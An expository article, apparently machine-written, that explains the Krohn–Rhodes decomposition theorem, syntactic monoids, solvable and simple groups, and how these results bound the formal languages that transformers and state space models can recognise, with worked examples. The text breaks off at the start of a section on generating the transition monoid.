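# The Krohn–Rhodes theorem and the formal languages that neural sequence models can express

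## Automata, monoids and sequence models: what the analysis needs

The Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965, is the algebraic result that a feedforward chain of two kinds of simple machine can simulate any finite-state machine. One kind overwrites a stored value, and the other shuffles its states reversibly. A deep neural network is also a feedforward chain, since each layer works on the output of the layers before it. Researchers therefore use the theorem to work out what transformers and other sequence models can compute. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash et al., 2022) uses it to show that transformers of constant depth can simulate a large class of finite-state machines.

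A language is a set of strings over a finite alphabet, and an architecture is a network design whose weights are not yet fixed. The question behind this work is whether, for a given language and architecture, some setting of the weights makes the network accept exactly the strings in the language, however long they are. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) points out that a maximum length would make every language finite, and many classes of language would then become identical.

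The analysis concerns regular languages, which can be recognized with a fixed amount of memory. For example, a fixed amount of memory is enough to track a variable with finitely many possible values through a program of any length.

### From automata to monoids

A finite automaton has a finite set of states, including a start state and some accepting states, and a transition rule that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. It processes a string one symbol at a time and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. A language, meaning a set of strings, is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it. A semiautomaton has states, input symbols and a transition rule, but no start state or accepting states.

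Parity is the standard small example. The language contains every string of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s, and its automaton has two states, "even" and "odd". A 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it. On the string 10110, starting from "even", the automaton moves through odd, odd, even, odd, odd, and it accepts because it ends in "odd".

Every string determines a map from states to states, which sends each starting state to the state the automaton reaches after reading the string. Joining two strings composes their maps. The set of all these maps is the automaton's transition monoid. A monoid is a set with an associative multiplication and an identity element. Here the multiplication is composition, and the identity is the map of the empty string. Parity's transition monoid has two members, "stay" and "switch", and switching twice is the same as staying. This is addition modulo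 2, written $\mathbb{Z}_2$.

An automaton can have more states than its language needs. A counter modulo 4 also recognises parity, if 1 and 3 are the accepting states, but its transition monoid is $\mathbb{Z}_4$. To get something that depends on the language alone, call two strings $u$ and $v$ equivalent when exchanging one for the other never affects membership:

$$u \sim v \quad\text{when, for all strings } x, y:\quad xuy \in L \iff xvy \in L.$$

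The equivalence classes form the syntactic monoid of $L$, which is also the transition monoid of its smallest deterministic automaton. For parity, two strings are equivalent exactly when their counts of 1s agree modulo 2, so the syntactic monoid is $\mathbb{Z}_2$ no matter which automaton recognizes the language.

Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, set out the two facts that make the syntactic monoid useful: a language is regular if and only if its syntactic monoid is finite, and the syntactic monoid divides the transition monoid of every automaton that recognises the language. A monoid $M$ divides a monoid $N$ if some submonoid of $N$ maps onto $M$ in a way that respects multiplication. Roughly, this means $N$ can simulate $M$. For example, $\mathbb{Z}_2$ divides $\mathbb{Z}_4$ because remainders modulo 4 determine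 remainders modulo 2. A recurrent network whose numbers have finitely many possible values is an automaton, though a very large one with more states than it needs. For such networks, Nowak and colleagues reduce the question of whether the network can recognise $L$ to whether the syntactic monoid of $L$ divides the network's transition monoid.

Both maps in the parity example are reversible, but automata often have maps that are not. One example is the automaton that accepts strings of a's and b's in which the number of a's after the last b is even (with no b, all the a's count). Two states are again enough. An a switches them, but a b sends both to "even", and the earlier state cannot be recovered from anything that follows. The transition monoid has four maps: stay, switch, "go to even" and "go to odd".

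Running an automaton amounts to multiplying in its transition monoid. The word problem for a monoid is to compute the product of a sequence of its elements, $m_1 m_2 \cdots m_n$. A model that solves this problem for the transition monoid can also recognise the automaton's language, by applying the product to the start state and checking whether the resulting state is accepting. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) treats updates to program variables as word problems, with x = 4 and x = x + 5 as different kinds of monoid element. Strobl and colleagues note a parallel in ordinary language, where "the child of the enemy of Ann" roughly applies one permutation of people after another.

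### Groups that break up and groups that do not

A group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse. The transition monoid of a finite automaton is a group exactly when every symbol permutes the states. Besides the counters $\mathbb{Z}_2$ and $\mathbb{Z}_3$, the examples that matter most are $S_3$ and $S_5$, the groups of all permutations of three and five objects, which have 6 and 120 elements. The 60 permutations in $S_5$ that can be made with an even number of pairwise swaps form the group $A_5$.

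A subgroup is a subset that is a group under the same operation. Splitting a group $G$ into smaller pieces requires a normal subgroup, which is a subgroup $N$ such that $gN = Ng$ for every $g$ in $G$. Multiplication of the sets $gN$ is then well defined, and they form a second group, the quotient $G/N$. A group is simple if it has more than one element and its only normal subgroups are itself and the identity. $\mathbb{Z}_2$ and $\mathbb{Z}_3$ are simple because the size of a subgroup divides the size of the group, and 2 and 3 are prime.

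The group $S_3$ is not simple, as an example in Liu and colleagues shows. A token sits on a ring of three places and has a direction, forward or backward. The input "advance" moves the token one place in the current direction, and "reverse" flips the direction. These two inputs generate six maps, which compose in the same way as the permutations in $S_3$. The rotations form a normal subgroup $\mathbb{Z}_3$, since reversing, rotating and reversing again is a rotation the other way. The quotient is $\mathbb{Z}_2$, which corresponds to the direction.

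So two counters can replace the six-state machine. The first tracks the direction modulo 2, using only the input. The second adds +1 or −1 modulo 3 at each "advance", depending on the first counter's state. If the machine starts at place 0 facing forward and reads advance, reverse, advance, advance, the second counter adds +1, −1 and −1. The total is −1, which is place 2 modulo 3. This arrangement is a small cascade, the kind of chain that the Krohn–Rhodes theorem is about.

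$A_5$ has no such split, which we can prove by counting. If a normal subgroup contains a permutation $n$, it must contain $gng^{-1}$ for every $g$ in $A_5$, so it consists of whole classes of permutations related in this way. The classes in $A_5$ have sizes 1, 12, 12, 15 and 20. A normal subgroup includes the identity, which is the class of size 1, and its total size must divide 60. Adding some but not all of the other classes gives a total of 13, 16, 21, 25, 28, 33, 36, 40, 45 or 48, none of which divides 60. The only normal subgroups therefore have sizes 1 and 60, so $A_5$ is simple.

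A finite group is solvable if it has a chain of subgroups from the identity to the whole group, each normal in the next, with every quotient a counter modulo a prime. $S_3$ is solvable by the chain just described. $A_5$ and $S_5$ are not solvable, because splitting off a factor $\mathbb{Z}_2$ from $S_5$ leaves $A_5$, which is not such a counter and cannot be broken down further. An automaton can solve the $S_5$ word problem with 120 states and one step per symbol. The problem is difficult for a transformer because its number of sequential steps stays fixed as the string grows.

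### Two kinds of layer

A transformer turns each input symbol into a vector, usually adds an encoding of its position, and passes the resulting sequence through a fixed number of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention comes first, and it is the only part that moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the layer computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, all by linear maps, and the output at position $i$ is a weighted average of values:

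$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the keys. The restriction to $j \le i$, the causal mask, keeps later symbols out of the average. Then a small feedforward network processes every position separately, with the same weights at each. Residual connections add the input of each part to its output, which is how later layers keep access to earlier results. To use the model as a recogniser, one typically takes the final vector at the last position and applies a yes-or-no threshold.

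In a single pass, each layer processes all positions at the same time, so the number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers and not on the length of the string. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps before it answers is much more powerful. Strobl and colleagues report a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that, with polynomially many such steps, transformers recognise exactly the languages decidable in polynomial time.

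A state space model, or SSM, works through the sequence in order. Its layer keeps a hidden state $h$ and updates it by

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + B(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the current input, and a position-wise network again follows. A general recurrent network, with any function of $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$ on the right-hand side, can simulate an automaton by copying its transition rule. The SSM update must be linear in $h_{t-1}$. Linearity is what makes the layer fast to train, because two such updates combine into one of the same form and a computer can merge them in pairs. It is also a restriction, and how severe depends on which matrices $A$ the design allows.

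A recurrence can compute parity with a single number as its state. Set $h_0 = 1$ and $B = 0$, and let $A$ be −1 for the symbol 1 and +1 for the symbol 0. After any string, $h$ is +1 if the count of 1s is even and −1 if it is odd. Many SSMs allow only non-negative multipliers, which rules out this construction. The Gated DeltaNet layer, which *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) analyses in detail, uses a richer matrix $A$. Its state is also a matrix, and its update has $A = \alpha_t(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})$ and $B = \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$. With $\alpha_t = \beta_t = 1$ and a key of length one, the update erases the value stored under the key $k_t$ and writes $v_t$ in its place.

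### Hard attention, precision and circuits

Softmax, the exponential weighting above, gives every position some weight, which complicates proofs. Theorists often replace it with hard attention, in which only the highest-scoring positions count. Suppose four positions have scores 1, 4, 4 and 2. Unique hard attention puts all the weight on the second position if ties go to the left, or on the third if they go to the right. Averaging hard attention splits the weight equally between the two. Averaging hard attention is the limit of softmax as the differences between scores grow, and Strobl and colleagues cite an argument that it is a realistic approximation of trained transformers.

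The analysis also depends on the number format. Fixed precision uses a constant number of bits, however long the input. Log precision uses a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to store a position or a count. Mixed precision uses fixed precision everywhere except inside the attention sum. An even average over $n$ positions needs weights of $1/n$, which fixed precision rounds to zero when $n$ is large enough. With ten binary places, this happens once $n$ passes 2,048.

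This rounding can reverse a comparison between architectures. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (2022) shows that averaging hard attention can simulate one standard form of unique hard attention and also recognise languages that this form cannot. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) finds that, at fixed precision, averaging attention is strictly weaker than unique attention. Both results hold, so a claim about what transformers can express is incomplete unless the type of attention and the arithmetic are specified.

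For upper limits, researchers compare networks with Boolean circuits, whose depth plays the part of the number of layers. All three classes below allow circuits of polynomial size:

- AC0 has constant depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs.
- TC0 adds majority gates, which output 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1.
- NC1 has gates with at most two inputs, and depth that grows with the logarithm of the input length.

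TC0 contains AC0, and NC1 contains TC0. Parity is outside AC0 but inside TC0, since majority gates can count. Every regular language is in NC1, because a circuit can multiply monoid elements in neighbouring pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and finish after about $\log_2 n$ rounds. Most researchers believe that TC0 is strictly smaller than NC1, but this is unproven. If they are right, the $S_5$ word problem lies outside TC0.

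Transformers with unique hard attention recognise only languages in AC0, so they cannot recognise parity. *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* (2023) shows that transformers with averaging hard attention can.

### Expressing, learning and generalising

"Transformers can do parity" might mean any of four things, and the evidence for them differs.

Saying that an architecture solves a word problem might mean that one network, with one set of weights, is right on strings of every length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* uses the phrase in this sense. Strobl and colleagues credit Chiang and Cholak (2022) with a construction for parity that uses ordinary softmax attention. Its position encoding includes $i/n$, the position divided by the length of the string, so a little information about length still comes from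 outside the weights.

A weaker claim allows a different network for each length $T$. Liu and colleagues work in this setting, and their parity construction has a single layer, in which attention adds up the 1s and the feedforward network reduces the sum modulo 2. The output has to alternate as the sum goes from 0 to $T$, so a feedforward network with one hidden layer needs more units as $T$ grows. This setting needs some limit on network size, because a wide enough network could memorise the answer to every string of length $T$. Circuit families can also use a different circuit for each length. Unless one simple procedure generates all the circuits (such a family is called uniform), circuits of constant depth can recognise even some languages that no computer program can decide. A construction is therefore stronger if it uses a single network for all lengths, while an impossibility proof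 is stronger if it rules out every family of networks, since that also rules out every single network of the same kind.

Neither claim implies that training will find the weights. Strobl and colleagues cite experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues (2020) in which transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 symbols, although a suitable transformer exists. But Liu and colleagues found that shallow transformers learned correct solutions for a wide variety of automata through standard training.

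Those solutions, however, did poorly at lengths absent from training. Length generalisation, meaning correct behaviour on inputs longer than any in the training data, is thus a fourth claim, and the third can be true of a trained model when the fourth is not. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* (2026) trained models on sequences of 8 to 256 variable assignments and tested them on up to 64,000. In the easiest task, every assignment repeated the variable's starting value. Transformers learned this task well at the training lengths. Those without position encodings began to fail as soon as the sequences grew longer than 256. Those with rotary encodings, a common way of marking relative position, stayed accurate up to roughly ten times the training length before declining, so a test that stopped at 1,000 assignments would have missed their failure.

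## What the Krohn–Rhodes theorem says

We split the ring with a direction into two counters above. These counters form a cascade, and each one only permutes its states. A cascade for an automaton that loses information also needs levels that overwrite a stored value.

### Cascades and wreath products

In a cascade of two semiautomata, level 1 reads only the input. Level 2 reads the input together with the state of level 1, and nothing flows back. Write $p\cdot\sigma$ for the state that follows $p$ when the symbol $\sigma$ arrives. If level 1 is in state $p$ and level 2 in state $q$, the update rule is

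$$(p, q)\cdot\sigma = \bigl(p\cdot\sigma,\;\; q\cdot(p,\sigma)\bigr).$$

Level 2 receives $\sigma$ and the state that level 1 had before $\sigma$ arrived, and it can work out level 1's new state from these. The old state is more useful than the new one because, after an overwriting symbol, the new state doesn't depend on the old one. In a longer cascade, level $k$ receives the input and the states of levels 1 to $k-1$.

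The language "the number of a's after the last b is even" has a small cascade of this kind. Level 1 stores $p$, the number of a's so far modulo 2, and ignores b. Level 2 stores a bit $q$, which an a leaves unchanged and a b replaces with $p$. So $q$ is the parity of the a's before the last b, and the string belongs to the language when $p = q$. On the string abaa, the cascade starts at $(p, q) = (0, 0)$ and moves through (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The final bits are equal, so the string is in the language, which is correct because two a's follow the last b.

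The wreath product is the algebraic form of the same arrangement. Let $N$ be a monoid of maps on the states of level 1, and $M$ a monoid of maps on the states of level 2. An element of the wreath product is a pair $(n, f)$, where $n$ is in $N$ and $f$ assigns a map in $M$ to every state of level 1. It sends the state $(p, q)$ to $(p\cdot n,\; q\cdot f(p))$. Two elements multiply, reading from left to right, by the rule

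$$(n, f)(n', f') = (nn',\, h), \qquad h(p) = f(p)\,f'(p\cdot n).$$

The argument of $f'$ is $p\cdot n$ because level 1 has already moved from $p$ to $p\cdot n$ when the second element acts.

In the example, the symbol a corresponds to the pair (switch, $f_a$), where $f_a(0)$ and $f_a(1)$ are both "keep". The symbol b corresponds to (stay, $f_b$), where $f_b(0)$ is "set to 0" and $f_b(1)$ is "set to 1". The product for the string ab has "switch" at level 1. When level 1 starts in state 0, the product has $f_a(0)f_b(1)$ at level 2, which is "keep" followed by "set to 1". Applying the product to (0, 0) gives (1, 1), the state the cascade reached after reading ab.

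Authors write the factors in different orders, which often causes mistakes. Nowak and colleagues put level 1 on the left of the wreath product sign $\wr$, to match how each layer of a deep recurrent network depends on the layer below. Diekert, Kufleitner and Steinberg (2011), in *The Krohn-Rhodes Theorem and Local Divisors*, put it on the right, as is more common in algebra. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* puts level 1 on the right in its formal definition, but its lemma on stacking layers assigns the leftmost factor to the first layers, so a reader who combines the two has to reverse the order in one of them.

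### The theorem for automata and for monoids

In a permutation automaton, every symbol permutes the states, so some number of repetitions of the symbol returns every state to itself. In a reset automaton, every symbol either leaves all the states alone or sends them all to the same state. The standard example is the flip-flop, which stores one bit and has the inputs "keep", "set to 0" and "set to 1". These three maps form the monoid $U_2$. The product of two "set" maps is the second one, because the later write erases the earlier one.

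Zimmermann (2020), in *On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata*, states the theorem for automata. Every finite automaton can be simulated by a cascade of permutation automata and reset automata. This means that some function $\varphi$ maps the states of the cascade onto the states of the automaton, and that corresponding states still correspond after both machines read the same input symbol. In the running example, $\varphi(p, q) = p + q$ modulo 2, with 0 for "even" and 1 for "odd". The permutation automata can also be chosen so that the transition monoid of each is a simple group and its states are the elements of that group.

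The second form is about monoids. Every finite monoid $M$ divides an iterated wreath product,

$$M \prec M_1 \wr M_2 \wr \cdots \wr M_k,$$

in which each factor is either $U_2$ or a simple group that itself divides $M$. The sign $\prec$ stands for "divides". Finiteness is essential. The language of strings with as many a's as b's has an infinite syntactic monoid, and the theorem does not apply to it. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) treats this as a real gap, because transformers can learn some such languages well enough to handle longer inputs.

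The result goes back to the doctoral work of Krohn at Harvard and Rhodes at MIT. They discussed it informally in the proceedings of a 1962 symposium in Brooklyn and submitted the full proof in July 1963. The published version, *Algebraic Theory of Machines. I* (Krohn and Rhodes, 1965), calls the flip-flop $U_3$, and some recent papers keep that name. Its $U_2$ is a smaller monoid with two elements, which most later authors call $U_1$.

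### Why the relation is division

The two-level cascade above shows why the theorem is stated in terms of division rather than equality. Its wreath product has $2 \times 3^2 = 18$ elements, since there are two maps at level 1 and, for each of the two states there, a choice of three maps at level 2. Strings of a's and b's produce only six of the 18, those for the empty string, a, b, ab, ba and aba. The original automaton has only four maps. Both b and ab send it to "even", but they are different maps in the cascade, because ab changes the parity of the total number of a's and b does not. Similarly, ba and aba both send the automaton to "odd" but differ in the cascade. The four-element monoid is therefore the image of a six-element submonoid of an 18-element monoid, which is what division requires.

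Choosing the levels differently would not give an exact copy of the original monoid. Diekert and colleagues point out that if a semidirect product contains a copy of the monoid of all maps from a set to itself, then one of its two factors already contains one. The wreath product is a special case of the semidirect product. The four maps of the running example are all the maps from a two-element set to itself. Neither $U_2$ nor any group contains a copy of them, so no wreath product of such pieces does either.

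### Which simple groups must appear

Krohn and Rhodes call a semigroup (a monoid that may lack an identity element) irreducible if it divides a semidirect product of two semigroups only when it divides at least one of them. They prove that the irreducible semigroups are the simple groups, which they call primes, and the divisors of the flip-flop, which they call units.

This determines which groups a decomposition needs. If a simple group $G$ divides $M$, then $G$ also divides every wreath product that $M$ divides, and because $G$ is irreducible, it must divide one of the factors. That factor cannot be a flip-flop, since only the trivial group divides $U_2$. Conversely, Krohn and Rhodes show that a set of groups, together with enough flip-flops, is sufficient to build $M$ if every simple group dividing $M$ divides some group in the set. The running example therefore needs a counter modulo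 2, or a larger group that contains one, and cannot be built from resets alone.

A single level can account for several of the simple groups that must appear. The simple groups that divide $A_5$ are $\mathbb{Z}_2$, $\mathbb{Z}_3$, $\mathbb{Z}_5$ and $A_5$ itself, and one level with the group $A_5$ covers all four. No cascade built only from flip-flops and the counters $\mathbb{Z}_2$, $\mathbb{Z}_3$ and $\mathbb{Z}_5$ can simulate $A_5$, however long it is.

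An automaton can also contain a group when no symbol permutes its states. For example, suppose an automaton has three states and one symbol $x$ that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 1 and 3 to 1. The map $x$ is not a permutation, because it sends no state to 3. But $x^2$ sends 1 to 1, 2 to 2 and 3 to 2, and $x^3$ equals $x$. So $x$ and $x^2$ form a copy of $\mathbb{Z}_2$ with $x^2$ as the identity, and any cascade for this automaton must be able to count modulo 2.

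### The comparison with prime factorisation

Krohn and Rhodes called their result a prime decomposition theorem, and it is often compared to factorising whole numbers. The pieces are irreducible in both cases, but a monoid has many Krohn–Rhodes decompositions. One trivial reason is that a cascade still simulates the automaton after unnecessary levels are added. In contrast, the only prime factorisation of 12 is 2 × 2 × 3. Finite groups have a similar uniqueness by the Jordan–Hölder theorem, since every way of splitting a group completely yields the same simple groups, each the same number of times.

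Different construction methods also produce different cascades. Diekert and colleagues give the example of the monoid of all 27 maps on three states. Their own method produces one stage with the group $S_2$ and one with $S_3$, along with one reset that stores one of 4 values and another that stores one of 9. The older holonomy method produces the same two groups, but its resets have only 2 and 3 values. A reset with $m$ values takes $m-1$ flip-flops, so the first cascade has 11 flip-flops and the second has 3. Both cascades contain $\mathbb{Z}_2$ twice and $\mathbb{Z}_3$ once.

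Decompositions of the same monoid can have different numbers of levels, so a measure of the monoid's complexity has to take a minimum. *The Margolis-Rhodes Monoid of a Graph* (2026) describes the standard measure, Krohn–Rhodes complexity. It is the smallest number of group blocks in any wreath product decomposition of the monoid that alternates between groups and aperiodic semigroups, which contain only trivial groups. The running example has complexity 1 because it needs at least one group and the cascade above has exactly one.

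The order of the levels also matters. In that cascade the counter comes first. If we swapped the two machines, the obvious approach of resetting the counter to zero at each b would fail, because the counter is a permutation automaton and no permutation sends both of its states to zero.

### How the proof works

The local-divisor proof by Diekert and colleagues starts with a monoid $M$ of maps on a state set $X$, together with all the constant maps "go to $x$". It splits this machine into two smaller ones and repeats the split until only groups with constant maps are left.

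If $M$ is a group, no splitting is necessary yet. If it is not, choose a set of generators for $M$ with none to spare. At least one of them, $c$, is not a permutation. Let $N$ be the monoid that the other generators produce. Any sequence of generators now has the form

$$u_0\; c\; u_1\; c\; u_2 \cdots c\; u_k,$$

where $c$ does not occur inside any $u_i$. The idea is to have level 1 deal with the stretch since the last $c$ and level 2 with everything before it. Level 1 stores $n$, the product of the generators since the last $c$, and returns to the identity whenever $c$ arrives. Level 2 stores $p$, the state in which the original machine was just after the last $c$. The current state of the original machine is then $p\cdot n$. When another $c$ arrives, level 2 has to move from $p$ to $p\cdot nc$, and it can do so because it receives $n$ from level 1.

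Before the first $c$ there is no such $p$, so level 1 stores the current state $x$ itself. The first $c$ then sets level 2 to $x\cdot c$. This is why the proof includes the constant maps.

The maps that level 2 needs form the local divisor of $M$ at $c$, written $M_c$. Its elements are $c$ and all products $cmc$, with the multiplication

$$mc \circ cn = mcn.$$

The two copies of $c$ that meet in the middle merge into one, which makes $c$ the identity element.

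Both new monoids are smaller than $M$. The monoid $N$ does not contain $c$, because no generator was redundant. The local divisor $M_c$ is a subset of $M$ that does not contain the identity map, because $c$ is not a permutation. Level 2 has fewer states than $X$, because its states are the possible results of $c$. Level 1 has more states than $X$, because it needs a state for each element of $X$ and each element of $N$. The induction is therefore on the size of the monoid, not the number of states. For example, if $M$ consists of all 27 maps on three states, $c$ can be the map that sends 3 to 2 and fixes the other states. Then $N$ is the group $S_3$, with 6 elements, and $M_c$ is a copy of the monoid of all four maps on two states. Only $M_c$ needs another round of decomposition, because $N$ is already a group.

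After the last round, every level is a group $G$ acting on some set $X$, plus constant maps. Such a level splits into a group below and a reset above. The lower part stores the product $g$ of all the group elements so far. The upper part stores a value $x$ such that the true state is $x\cdot g$. When the input is the constant map "go to $x_0$", the upper part stores $x_0\cdot g^{-1}$ and the lower part does not change. The automaton of the running example already has this form, with $G = \mathbb{Z}_2$ and b as the constant map "go to even". On input b, the upper part stores $0 - p$, which equals $p$ modulo 2, as in the cascade given earlier.

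Two easy steps finish the proof. The first replaces a reset with many values by several flip-flops side by side. For three values 0, 1 and 2, one flip-flop holds 0 or 1, another holds 0 or 2, and the stored value is the larger of the two. The second step splits a group that is not simple along a normal subgroup, just as $S_3$ split into a direction and a rotation.

Each round replaces one monoid by two, so the number of levels can grow exponentially. Diekert and colleagues prove that fewer than $|M|\,(|M|+|X|)\,2^{|M|}$ levels are enough. For the running example this bound is 384, although two levels suffice. Software for computing decompositions relies on the holonomy method, whose bound is exponential in the number of states instead of the number of maps. That bound is usually much better, but the proof is more technical.

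### Four classes of regular language

Restricting the factors gives four classes of finite monoid, each containing the one before. A language belongs to a class if its syntactic monoid does. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* uses these classes to rank state-tracking tasks, and each matches a logic for describing strings. (They match circuit classes too, which is how researchers prove limits on transformers.)

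| Class | Factors allowed | Example language | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | $U_1$ | Some a has a b later in the string | Linear temporal logic with "at some earlier position" as its only temporal operator |
| Aperiodic | $U_2$ | $(ab)^*$: ab repeated any number of times | First-order logic with order |
| Solvable | $U_2$ and $\mathbb{Z}_p$ for primes $p$ | The number of a's after the last b is even | First-order logic with order and modular quantifiers |
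| All finite monoids | $U_2$ and all simple groups | Sequences of permutations in $A_5$ whose product is the identity | Monadic second-order logic |

The monoid $U_1$ has two elements, 1 and 0, and any product that includes 0 is 0. It describes a bit that a machine can set but never clear. Two such bits are enough for the R-trivial example. The machine sets the first when it reads an a, and the second when it reads a b while the first is set. In the matching logic, the condition is $\mathsf{P}(b \wedge \mathsf{P}a)$, where $\mathsf{P}$ means "at some earlier position" and the evaluation starts from the end of the string.

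A monoid $M$ is R-trivial if $xM = yM$ implies $x = y$, where $xM$ is the set of all products that begin with $x$. This means that if multiplying $x$ on the right can give $y$, and multiplying $y$ on the right can give $x$, then $x = y$. If a language's syntactic monoid is R-trivial, a run of its smallest automaton never returns to a state it has left. The language of strings that end in b is not in this class, because its smallest automaton can move back and forth between two states.

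The Krohn–Rhodes theorem does not distinguish this class, because its smallest piece is $U_2$. Price Stiffler published the characterisation by $U_1$, a refinement of the theorem, in 1973. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026) uses Stiffler's work because some kinds of transformer may be unable to implement a flip-flop, and would then be unable to implement any piece of a decomposition into flip-flops.

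#### Resets only: the star-free languages

A monoid is aperiodic if every element $x$ satisfies $x^n = x^{n+1}$ for some $n$, so that repeating an input eventually stops having any effect. A finite monoid is aperiodic exactly when it contains no group with more than one element. By the theorem, every finite aperiodic monoid therefore divides a wreath product of copies of the flip-flop $U_2$. Conversely, a wreath product of flip-flops contains no group with more than one element, because if it did, some nontrivial simple group would have to divide $U_2$, and none does.

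The language $(ab)^*$ is recognized by a cascade of two resets. Level 1 stores the last symbol, starting with b. Level 2 is a bit that records an error if the new symbol equals the one stored in level 1, which it reads before level 1 updates. The machine accepts if there was no error and the last symbol is b. In *Logic Meets Algebra*, Tesson and Thérien compute the syntactic monoid of this language. It has six elements, 1, a, b, ab, ba and 0, with $aa = bb = 0$, $aba = a$ and $bab = b$. Every element satisfies $x^2 = x^3$, so the monoid is aperiodic. It is not R-trivial, because multiplying a on the right by b gives ab, and multiplying ab on the right by a gives $aba = a$.

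Schützenberger proved in 1965 that the regular languages with aperiodic syntactic monoids are exactly the star-free languages. A star-free expression builds a language from single letters and the empty set by means of union, concatenation and complement, without the star that stands for unlimited repetition. The usual expression $(ab)^*$ contains a star, but the language has another description. Its non-empty strings are those that start with a, end with b and contain neither aa nor bb:

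$$a\emptyset^c \,\cap\, \emptyset^c b \,\cap\, (\emptyset^c aa\,\emptyset^c)^c \,\cap\, (\emptyset^c bb\,\emptyset^c)^c.$$

The superscript $c$ marks a complement, so $\emptyset^c$ is the set of all strings. A union with the empty string completes the language.

One half of the theorem, that star-free languages have aperiodic monoids, is fairly easy to prove. The converse requires a detailed understanding of these monoids. Kufleitner's *Star-Free Languages and Local Divisors* proves it using the local divisors described above. The theorem implies that the running example has no star-free expression, because the powers of the map "switch" alternate forever between "switch" and "stay".

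McNaughton and Papert proved in 1971 that the star-free languages are also the languages that first-order logic can define. The logic's variables stand for positions in a word, and its formulas can compare positions and refer to the letters they hold. For example, a sentence can define $(ab)^*$ by requiring that every b has a position before it, every a has a position after it, and any two equal letters have another position between them. Full linear temporal logic defines the same languages as first-order logic.

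#### Resets and counters

A finite monoid is solvable if every group inside it is solvable. The matching logic adds modular quantifiers to first-order logic. The formula $\exists^{0 \bmod 2}x\,\phi(x)$ means that the number of positions with the property $\phi$ is even. The running example becomes

$$\exists^{0 \bmod 2}x\,\bigl(Q_a x \wedge \neg\exists y\,(x < y \wedge Q_b y)\bigr),$$

where $Q_a x$ means that position $x$ holds an a. In words, an even number of a's have no b after them.

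Krohn and Rhodes found a way to recognise many solvable machines from their cycles. Their test applies to an automaton without redundant states and uses the primes $p$ for which some string moves $p$ different states round in a cycle. If there are no such primes, the automaton can be built from resets alone. If there are at most two, or all of them are odd, it can be built from resets and counters modulo those primes. The two-prime case uses Burnside's theorem on groups, and the odd-prime case uses Feit and Thompson's. The automaton for $A_5$ meets neither condition, because it has cycles of lengths 2, 3 and 5.

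Tesson and Thérien explain why logic and algebra match so closely. The quantifier "there is a position such that" needs a bit that is set once, which is $U_1$, and a modular quantifier needs a counter. Nesting quantifiers corresponds to stacking machines. A formula about a position may refer to what comes after it as well as before, so the stacking has to be two-sided. With a two-sided product, every finite monoid divides an iterated product of simple groups and copies of $U_1$. Flip-flops become unnecessary because the last write is a write with no other write after it, and existence checks can find it. The components needed therefore depend on whether a level can use the whole string or only the past.

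#### All regular languages

Allowing every simple group gives all finite monoids, and so all regular languages. The example in the table uses $A_5$ because it is the smallest simple group that is not a counter.

Büchi showed in 1960 that monadic second-order logic, in which variables can also stand for sets of positions, defines exactly the regular languages. A sentence describing an automaton in this logic uses one set for each state. The sentence is true when the positions can be divided among the sets so that the first position fits the start state, neighbouring positions obey the transition rule, and the last position is in an accepting state. For the $A_5$ language this takes 60 sets, one for each permutation.

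## How to decompose a given language

To decompose a regular language, we first minimise an automaton for it. We then list the maps in the minimal automaton's transition monoid, look for groups among them, and build a cascade from the pieces those groups require. Minimising is fast, but the later steps can take exponential time. We can still do them by hand for the running example, "the number of a's after the last b is even".

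### Minimising the automaton

Minimizing the automaton starts with deleting every state that no string can reach from the start state. The next step is to merge states from which the automaton accepts exactly the same strings. The usual method begins with two blocks, the accepting states and the rest, and splits a block whenever some symbol sends two of its states to different blocks. When no more blocks split, each block becomes one state. The running example has one accepting state and one non-accepting state, so it is already minimal.

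*An Introduction to Finite Automata and their Connection to Logic* (Straubing and Weil, 2010) describes an automaton that reads a binary number from the right and decides whether it is divisible by 3. The automaton tracks the remainder modulo 3 of the part read so far and whether the number of digits read is even or odd. It needs this parity because the powers of 2 leave remainders 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on, so a digit 1 adds either 1 or 2 to the remainder. These six states can be reduced to three. Remainder 1 after an even number of digits is equivalent to remainder 2 after an odd number, because the same continuations complete a multiple of 3. The other four states merge in pairs for the same reason. In the minimal automaton, the digit 0 swaps two of the three states and the digit 1 swaps a different pair. These swaps generate all six permutations of the states, so the syntactic monoid is $S_3$.

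Here minimising changed the number of states but not the monoid. In other cases the monoid of a non-minimal automaton contains a group that minimising removes. Suppose an automaton for $(ab)^*$ has four states in a ring, 0 to 3, and moves round it on a, b, a, b, while any other input leads to an error state. It accepts in states 0 and 2. The string ab exchanges these two states, so the transition monoid contains $\mathbb{Z}_2$ and any cascade for this automaton must be able to count modulo 2. But the language is star-free, so it can be recognised without such a counter. States 0 and 2 are equivalent, and minimising removes the group by merging them.

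### Generating the transition monoid

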